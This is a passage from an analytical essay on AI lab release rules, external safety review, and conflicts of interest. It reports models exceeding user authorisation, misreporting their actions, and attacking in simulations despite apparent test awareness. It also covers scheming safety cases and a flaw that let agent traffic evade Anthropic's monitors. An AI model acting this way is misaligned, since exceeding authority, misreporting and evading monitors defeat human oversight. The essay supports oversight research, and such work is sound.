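In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model that fell short of its safety standard, to its own obvious disadvantage. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

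The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that investors had recently been reacting badly to news about model safety, so the announcement would have been a poor way to please them if OpenAI was only trying to make its technology sound powerful. Because the decision went against OpenAI's interest, it is fairly strong evidence that the standard restrained the company on this occasion. The loss was limited, however, because OpenAI intended to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

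A comparison with the previous model has one of the advantages of preregistration, because the previous model's scores already existed and nobody could adjust them to suit the new one. But OpenAI could still choose which evaluations counted and how large a decline was acceptable, and the public reports do not show whether it had decided either beforehand.

The predecessor may also be a poor standard. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A new model could match that record and still be dangerous. And if a lab tolerates a small decline with each new model, its models can become much worse over time.

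### A template for one release decision

The following example rule, with invented numbers, covers only whether a model stays within its authority well enough for release. A lab would write the rule down, and preferably publish it, before it had a trained model to test.

| Part of the rule | What the lab commits to |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of 1,000 simulated office tasks in which the model goes beyond what its user authorised, tested on the exact version intended for release |
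| Bar | Release only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 2% |
| Ambiguous results | Count a task as a violation if the graders disagree or part of the record is missing |
| Repeat tests | Allow one, with new tasks, and only after developers have changed the model |
| Amendments | People with no stock in the lab decide. They may tighten the rule at any time, but a looser rule applies only to models that nobody has begun to test |
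| Public log | Give the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and the results that staff had already seen |

Suppose the model commits 14 violations, a rate of 1.4%. It fails because the confidence interval extends to about 2.3%, above 2%. An official without a written rule might approve it because 1.4% looks well below 2%. To pass, the model must commit no more than 11 violations, and a model whose true rate is 2% has only about a 2% chance of doing so.

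The limit on repeat tests matters for the same reason as in drug trials. If the lab could test this model five times and keep the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to about 10%, compared with about 4% with a single repeat.

The strict bar would also fail a model with a true rate of 1%, which the lab would be happy to release, about 30% of the time. The lab can reduce these false alarms without lowering the bar by running more tests. With 5,000 tasks and the same 2% limit, such a model would almost always pass. A lab that complains about false alarms should therefore consider a larger test before it asks for a looser rule.

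At Anthropic, the two officers who approve risk reports also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The template separates these roles so that the people who want to use a model cannot propose an easier test for it.

The log could build on one that Anthropic already keeps for its safety roadmap, a public list of goals. An entry for 10 July 2026 records a change to the company's planned deadline for updating Claude's published constitution, from within 90 days of relevant internal changes to within 90 days of deploying models trained on them. Readers can see from the two wordings that the 90 days may now start later. The template's log would also record what staff knew that day about pending results. Someone would still have to compare each decision with the original rule, which the medical journals in the COMPare project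 often failed to do.

### Where the template breaks

Models can become too capable for a test to measure, and METR notes that this is how Anthropic came to rely on a staff survey in February 2026. A lab can write in advance that such a test can never be used to clear a model, and name its replacement. But if the replacement is not ready, the lab must either hold back every new model or invent a standard while a release is waiting.

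One of Anthropic's newer tests, CoBench, leaves more room for improvement. It measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, leaving out those that Claude Mythos Preview solved reliably. thezvi reports that the company's internal Model 2 scored 62.8%, and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Having that figure on record before any model reaches it is helpful, but it is still an estimate, since nobody has yet been able to check whether a model that scores 85% can do the researchers' jobs.

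A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Jackson notes that GPT-6 Astra often appeared to be aware that it was in a simulation, although it attacked anyway. A more careful model might stay within its authority only while it believed someone was grading it. The lab could decide beforehand to disregard any test in which the model's output mentions such a suspicion, but it might then have no valid test for the models it most needs to check.

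Preregistration can't correct a threshold that was wrong from the start. An official who owns stock might choose 2% when a neutral person would have chosen 0.5%, and then follow the rule exactly. He may even know roughly how the model will score, because the lab has tested earlier versions. Setting the threshold earlier helps somewhat, since he then knows less about which threshold would be convenient, but having someone else choose it helps more.

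New information is harder to handle because a good rule has to respond to some of it. Suppose the model fails with 14 violations, and engineers then discover that a software fault caused six of them. The correction may be valid, and if so the lab should take it into account. But the engineers found the fault because they were examining failures, and it may also have hidden violations among the passes. Under the template, they would have to repair the software and use the one repeat test, on 1,000 new tasks, rather than subtract six from 14. This takes longer and would sometimes delay a model that was safe all along. The template also allows a repeat only if developers have changed the model, so the lab would need an explicit exception for broken tests, and someone without a stake in the result to decide when it applies.

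Other discoveries concern dangers that the rule never covered. A model might pass every office task and then prove able to help design a weapon. thezvi makes a similar objection to Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, arguing that dealing with those eight does not deal with the ones the company didn't think of. A pass should therefore allow a release but not require it, and officials should remain free to refuse for reasons the rule doesn't list.

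That freedom does not determine how serious a newly discovered danger is. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's overall risk ratings have no strict boundary between "very low" and "low". In August the company retroactively raised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes a review, written by Claude and published by Anthropic, that calls the decision to raise the risk level "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. They had no agreed threshold, so the outcome depended on whose judgment prevailed.

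## Review by people outside the lab

When senior people inside a lab disagree about how serious a danger is, someone without stock in the company could look at the same evidence and reach a separate judgment. Labs have begun to invite people who don't work for them to assess their safety cases. This external review is useful only if the reviewers would have objected to a bad safety case. Yet the lab may choose the reviewers, pay them, decide what they see and control what they publish. It may also be free to carry on if they object.

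Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. A reviewer who takes no money from the lab may still see only the documents it selects. Another may see everything but be unable to publish any of it.

### Auditors paid by the factories they inspected

The strongest test of such arrangements took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to commission yearly pollution audits and each chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan compared the auditors' figures with independent measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

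A clean report from these auditors was almost worthless. Take 100 plants, of which 59 break the limit, and assume that the seven plants reported for breaking it really did so. The other 52 offenders received clean reports, as did all 41 law-abiding plants, so

$$P(\text{breaks the limit} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{52}{52 + 41} \approx 0.56$$

Someone who read the report would have lowered the chance of a violation from 59% to 56%.

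The economists then changed the rules for about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, without telling the auditors which ones, and in the second year they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, where the risk of action by the regulator was greatest.

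Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or repeat measurements would achieve without the other. Much of the false reporting was also probably deliberate. A lab's reviewer is more likely to be honest but slightly too lenient, so the experiment is weaker evidence about lab reviews. Repeat measurements would expose honest mistakes as well as lies, but only where there is something to measure again, such as the emissions from a chimney. Nobody has an instrument that shows whether a reviewer was right to call a risk "low".

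More inspection is not always enough, either. In a second Gujarat experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the regulator's inspection rate at some plants, and compliance improved only slightly. The regulator was prepared to punish extreme violators, but the extra inspections, which were random, found fewer of them than the inspections it had chosen itself.

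Payment by the client also seems to influence professionals with reputations to protect. The credit rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's was stricter than Moody's while investors paid it. After the switch, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds where it had more to gain from leniency, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. The study does not establish that the higher ratings were wrong, but a general improvement in method would not obviously have raised ratings only for those bonds.

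### Choosing among reviewers and burying reviews

A lab can get a misleading result from reviewers who are all perfectly honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent reviewer approves 90% of sound safety cases and 20% of flawed ones. One approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and raises the chance that a case is sound from 50% to 82%. Now suppose the lab can quietly consult up to three independent reviewers and publish the first approval it gets. The ratio becomes

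$$\frac{1 - 0.1^3}{1 - 0.8^3} = \frac{0.999}{0.488} \approx 2.0$$

and the same published approval raises the chance only to 67%. Readers who don't know about the other reviewers will trust it too much.

A veto over publication causes a different problem, because it lets the lab hide a bad verdict. If the lab consults only one reviewer, a published approval is still 4.5 times as likely for a sound case as for a flawed one. Readers who know that a review took place can also recover most of the information in a suppressed verdict, since silence is eight times as likely for a flawed case as for a sound one (0.8 against 0.1). Readers who don't know about the review can't infer anything from silence. A reviewer who cannot publish his findings should therefore at least be allowed to announce that he completed a review. These figures assume that the veto doesn't affect the verdict itself, but a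 reviewer who wants his work published has a reason to soften it.

### Six outsiders and a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness (a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running) to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

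*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a detailed review of this argument by six people, each working about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns. The team then checked the logic claim by claim, worked out its own account of how the model could do harm, searched for counterexamples, and built three arguments for the opposite conclusion.

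Many of the gaps they found concerned what the case covered. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. It applied to "internal deployment" but did not say whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome. It also did not specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or what would make the case expire. The last omission is serious because the case depended on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to improve some of them. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions or had written it as research.

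People inside the company could easily have missed such gaps, since they knew what they meant by "internal deployment".

The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing enormous damage, and described its support for this as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They cited two disasters in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

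This objection is good but incomplete. Both disasters were accidents, and a model trying to cause one might still need stealth to get its change approved. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the safety case depended on ordinary oversight being reliable, and the CrowdStrike failure alone puts that in doubt. The review showed that the published argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety had gaps, not that the model was dangerous.

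The reviewers recommend that developers give outside reviewers a definition of the harm, a description of the system and its surroundings, the decision the case will inform, the period for which it holds, and the underlying hazard analysis. Outside reviewers should then independently work out how harm could occur and compare their findings with the developer's list. Two team members also asked whether each piece of evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the idea behind a likelihood ratio. They found that the exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but the results were not directly useful.

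Six part-time reviewers with a published paper could therefore find a good deal in the equivalent of about four months of one person's work. But they were slow, as their paper is dated April 2026, a year after Google first made Gemini 2.5 Pro available. They also had no power to make the company revise anything.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR has had much deeper access to a lab, and its terms with Anthropic have changed several times. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR worked from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For a later report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and published its opinion of Anthropic's redactions. For the February risk report, METR also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review, so it could see what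 the company's own staff had already criticised. In early 2026, though, Anthropic could still veto publication.

In March a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one of the flaws this exposed. Changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as though it came from somewhere else, so the monitors ignored it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. A reviewer who saw only documents would probably have read that the monitors were working.

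The depth of access still varied between reviews. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment based mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR was unpaid. It wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR's approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because readers see only the version both organizations could agree on.

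On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto.

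By then METR was nine weeks into its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it used free computing credit from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

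When METR published the results in November, it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

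The reason is plausible, since a rival would like to know how Anthropic uses AI to do research. But nobody outside can check whether a particular redaction protects a trade secret or spares the company embarrassment. A reader who used to rely on Anthropic's word now relies largely on METR's. This is an improvement if METR's staff have no stake in the answer, though the reader still can't follow the argument. In the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. METR saw more this time, and the most revealing evidence is likely to be the most sensitive, so the contrast need not mean that Anthropic has become more secretive.

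The redactions did not stop METR from publishing its disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold.

The table compares METR's position in this study with that of the auditors in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | The factory | Chance | Anthropic |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool | Not Anthropic, apart from free computing credit |
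| Who checked the reviewer's work | Hardly anyone | Engineers repeating some measurements | Nobody with a formal duty to do so |
| Who received the full findings | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic; the public saw a redacted version |
| Who could penalise the company | The regulator | The regulator | Not METR |

METR did better than the old Gujarat auditors on payment, but it had no regulator behind it.

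### Anthropic's test of independence

Anthropic asks that its evaluators have expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and that they be independent of the company they evaluate. They should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture tests this definition. Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on the fee, but it has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because it also has a business group that helps clients adopt Claude, which the two companies announced in December 2025. The bond ratings suggest that a big firm with many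 customers can still be more lenient to the ones who pay.

METR takes no fee, but it can study a lab's internal systems only if the lab lets it in. No evaluator could avoid this operational dependence without legal backing.

### What the reformers propose

Several groups have proposed plans for outside review that address different weaknesses. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) has the narrowest aim, to check whether a company follows its own safety policy. The paper sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for who conducts the review, what they examine and how the findings affect decisions. Such a review would catch a lab that skipped a promised test. It would be less useful when the policy leaves the decision to an official's judgment, as more of Anthropic's now does, because an official who judges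 badly has still complied with the policy.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the practices themselves as well as compliance. Their lowest level of assurance corresponds to the best of current practice, and they would like the leading companies to reach the next level soon, with more access for auditors and less reliance on company statements. To protect independence they call for:

- compulsory disclosure of financial relationships
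- standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor
- waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, in either direction
- an urgent search for ways of paying auditors other than by the company they audit
- a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw accreditation

The last of these is closest to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Standard terms would make it harder for labs to shop for an auditor, and random assignment would prevent it entirely.

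Charnock and colleagues focus on access and publication. They propose that outside evaluators work inside a lab continuously, with the same access to information as its own risk assessors, and that the lab give reasons for refusing any request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The lab could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. One senior employee would be accountable for the lab's response. Unresolved serious concerns would go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government.

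They prefer a continuous presence partly because a lab that chooses when to invite reviewers may invite them when it expects good news. But they also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, though it would in effect restore the veto. A lab that used one should at least have to announce it.

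Some of the people making these proposals would benefit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has three co-authors from METR and others from Apollo Research and Transluce, all organizations that evaluate AI models. These co-authors know the work better than almost anyone, but they also have an interest in increasing demand for it.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, most outside review of AI labs is still voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord in which they pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

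The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Charnock and colleagues note, it commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company can skip the evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

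California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outsiders were involved before a release, but it does not require them to involve any. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assessed the risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian law and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

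Illinois' SB 315 contains the firmest requirement, an annual independent audit of compliance, but the developer is to "retain" the auditor. A company that picks and pays its own auditor is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory under the old rules, unless somebody also checks the auditor.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act would also station government evaluators inside the companies.

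The power to stop a lab's work would change an embedded reviewer's position. Charnock and colleagues cite American meat plants, which cannot slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. By contrast, if METR's six evaluators walked out of Anthropic in protest, the company could continue training models without interruption.

### A small world of reviewers

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties that are too close. As evidence of these ties, he cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would generally be considered to have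 a conflict of interest.

The criticism about staff numbers is the weakest of the three. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and two people can learn a lot if the operator has to answer them. METR lacks the inspectors' legal authority. Staff numbers do matter for some tasks. When METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, they spent six days on site and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also could not question the model involved.

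The social ties are harder to dismiss, because people readily absorb the views of those around them without noticing. They are also hard to avoid, because few people can assess a frontier model and most of them learned how at a lab or among people who work at one. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave only reviewers who could not have found the flaw in its monitoring. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the embedded team's co-workers outside the lab should periodically review its findings. That would help counter the influence of friendships made on the job, but it would do less about an outlook that the whole organisation shares.

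Some parts of a safety review don't require AI insiders. Most of the gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case were the kind that engineers from other industries know how to look for, such as an undefined harm or a missing expiry date. A lab could have people with no connection to the AI world check for these gaps and reserve the scarce specialists for reviewing its infrastructure.

Reviewers also receive money indirectly. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has called for independent evaluators inside labs. He traces the funding of many of them to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and finds that people move between the evaluators, their funders and the labs. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on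 policy and ethics. A reviewer who learned to worry about AI from the same charities as the lab's founders may be biased in either direction, trusting the founders too much or being too alarmed by their models.

His second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds that the employment check in the Forum's independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He illustrates the gaps with an invented founder who gives his shares in a lab to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While the founder is reviewing the lab, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The founder also worries that a harsh report would mean no more invitations.

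A waiting period would deal with the problem of job offers from the lab. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues mention this rule when discussing how to keep a lab's secrets from its competitors, but a similar rule for evaluators would do more for independence if it barred them from joining the lab they had just reviewed.

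The hope of being invited back is harder to address, because a reviewer can feel it without any offer or payment. As long as access is a favour, every evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold suggests that this incentive does not silence METR. But METR agreed that the risk itself was low, and little depended on the threshold. A finding that stopped a profitable release would be a much harder test, and no outside reviewer has yet had to make one while relying on the lab's favour for access.

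Secrecy makes these suspicions hard to settle because the public cannot compare a redacted report with the evidence. A lab could show the unredacted material to a second reviewer it did not choose, and let that person publish one sentence on whether the first reviewer's conclusion was reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Of these readers, only a regulator has no financial tie to the company.

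Finally, reviewers have blind spots too, and their claim to be independent is only another introspective report. When researchers told forensic experts which side had hired them, some leaned towards that side without noticing. It makes sense to measure how much reviewers miss, which a lab could do by planting a few known faults in a monitoring system or a draft safety case and counting how many the reviewers catch.

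Two teams working separately can provide an estimate without any planted faults. Suppose that the first team finds 12 flaws in a safety case, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team caught half of the first team's flaws (6 of 12), so if the teams are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find, it probably caught about half of all the flaws there are:

$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

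Together the two teams found 16 flaws, which leaves about four that neither noticed. If both teams trained in the same place and look for the same things, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the true number of missed flaws will be higher than four.

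## Disclosure, recusal and removing the financial stake

Besides having outside reviewers check its reasoning, a lab can address the conflict of interest directly. It can require officials to disclose their stock, exclude them from decisions that affect its value, or give those decisions to people who have never held any. Disclosure is the least demanding of these measures for officials, but it has the weakest experimental support.

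### Declaring the interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. One student, the estimator, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Another, the adviser, could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses learned of this incentive.

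| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Estimators who received the warning guessed $6.02 below the advice on average, compared with $3.35 for those who did not. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, more than the extra discount of $2.67, so the warned estimators guessed higher than the others. They also earned less, while their advisers earned more.

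Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons disclosure made the advice worse. An adviser who expects the listener to discount his advice can exaggerate to make up for it. He may also feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has had fair warning.

An official who does not notice his bias would not exaggerate on purpose, so a lab might avoid that part of the problem. But readers of its risk reports would still have the same difficulty as the estimators, who knew they should distrust the advice but not by how much. Learning that the people behind a report own stock does not help readers decide whether "low" should be "moderate".

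In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A junior researcher whose boss declares a large shareholding and then argues for a release may feel the same pressure, which is a reason to collect opinions privately and in writing.

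Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down. Sah's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) adds that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers see their job as putting the client first, and increase it when they see the exchange as ordinary business.

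At a lab that pays everyone partly in stock, officials cannot avoid a conflict of interest. Readers would also learn almost nothing from a bare declaration of ownership, because every official would make the same one. They would learn more if each official disclosed how much stock he holds, when it vests and how much he has pledged.

### Telling reviewers what the authors stand to gain

Expert readers might make better use of a disclosure than students guessing the value of coins. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, a randomised trial in the BMJ with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts submitted to an emergency medicine journal. Some reviewers received the authors' declarations of interest before writing their reviews, and the rest did not.

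The two groups' average ratings of overall quality differed by 0.04 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.14). The declarations also did not significantly change the ratings of papers whose authors had conflicts. The trial therefore rules out a large average effect, although a few reviewers may have noticed a problem because they read a declaration.

Most contributors to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) work at the research organisation RAND or at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for labs. The paper declares that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. RAND's peer reviewers received the full declaration, and the paper justifies this by saying that research shows reviewers scrutinise work more closely when they know its authors' conflicts. The disclosure statement cites no study for this,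 and the BMJ trial, which tested almost exactly that claim, did not find the effect.

Some research does show readers reacting to conflicts of interest. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in a trial when the summary named a drug company as its funder. But their confidence fell about as much for rigorous trials as for weak ones, so they were trusting industry research less in general rather than scrutinizing each trial more closely.

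Besides disclosing the conflicts, RAND chose reviewers with no financial interest in the affected organisations and asked them whether the study's design could favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. These instructions give a reviewer something to look for and may well work better than a disclosure form attached to a manuscript, though the BMJ trial did not test them.

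### Why the law does not ask judges to search themselves

Under American law, a judge may have to leave a case even if he sincerely believes he is impartial. The leading decision is *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused several requests to step aside, and voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the verdict.

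The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he should have stepped aside. It asked whether such an interest created too great a risk of bias "under a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness", and did not decide whether he was biased. It accepted that he had examined his own motives and found nothing improper. But the majority reasoned that a judge's search of his own motives is private and hard for others to review, so the standard has to rest on facts others can see.

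A federal statute takes the same approach. A judge must withdraw from any case in which his impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". He must also withdraw if he knows that he owns any stock in one of the parties, however little. The second rule is crude, but nobody has to estimate how much a small shareholding matters. The majority in *Caperton* drew no such line, and Chief Justice Roberts's dissent listed 40 questions it had left open, beginning with how much money is too much.

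The West Virginia court later reheard the appeal without Benjamin and again ruled for Massey, this time by 4–1. The second ruling is better evidence that Massey had the stronger legal case, because nobody could attribute it to the chief executive's $3 million.

Recusal often fails when the conflicted person has to initiate it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had heard cases involving companies in which they or their families owned stock, despite a rule against it. Even a clear rule therefore needs someone else to check the holdings. About two-thirds of the judges' rulings on contested motions favoured their or their family's financial interests, though this alone doesn't show bias, because large companies may usually win such motions.

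The "rule of necessity" is an exception to recusal that allows conflicted judges to sit when no unconflicted judge is available. The Supreme Court applied it in *United States v. Will* (1980), where federal judges had sued over their own pay and every federal judge had an interest in the answer. A lab where almost everyone owns stock could make the same argument about nearly every release.

### Votes on American drug panels

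The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether to approve drugs. The members' industry ties and votes are on record, so researchers can estimate how recusal would have changed the results.

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of members were recused. The researchers recounted the votes on particular drugs without the conflicted participants. At most meetings the margin became less favourable to the drug, but the majority never changed sides.

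Pham-Kanter (2014) examined almost 15 years of votes in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*. Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, and members who had sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If other members were equally likely to vote either way, these ratios would correspond to a 60% and an 83% chance of voting for the drug. Members who also had ties to competing companies did not show this tendency. Companies may have recruited advisers who already favoured their products, so the ties may not have caused the votes.

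The two studies are compatible, because a few biased members rarely decide a vote. Suppose each unbiased member of an 11-person panel is equally likely to vote for or against a drug. If three members have conflicts of interest that raise their chance of voting yes to 60%, the chance of a majority for the drug rises from 50% to about 57%. The difference would be smaller for a clearly good or bad drug.

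Now give all 11 members the same conflict. The chance of a majority for the drug becomes

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{11-k}\approx 0.75$$

Individual bias is no larger on this second panel, but there are no unbiased members to dilute it. A lab resembles this panel, so the finding that recusal would have reversed no drug votes is little reassurance about labs.

Recusal also has a drawback on these panels. A 2007 study that the FDA commissioned from the Eastern Research Group found that members who needed a waiver for a conflict of interest tended to have stronger scientific credentials. Companies pay the people who know most about a disease, so excluding them all may leave a panel with fewer conflicts of interest but less expertise.

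### Keeping sales representatives out of hospitals

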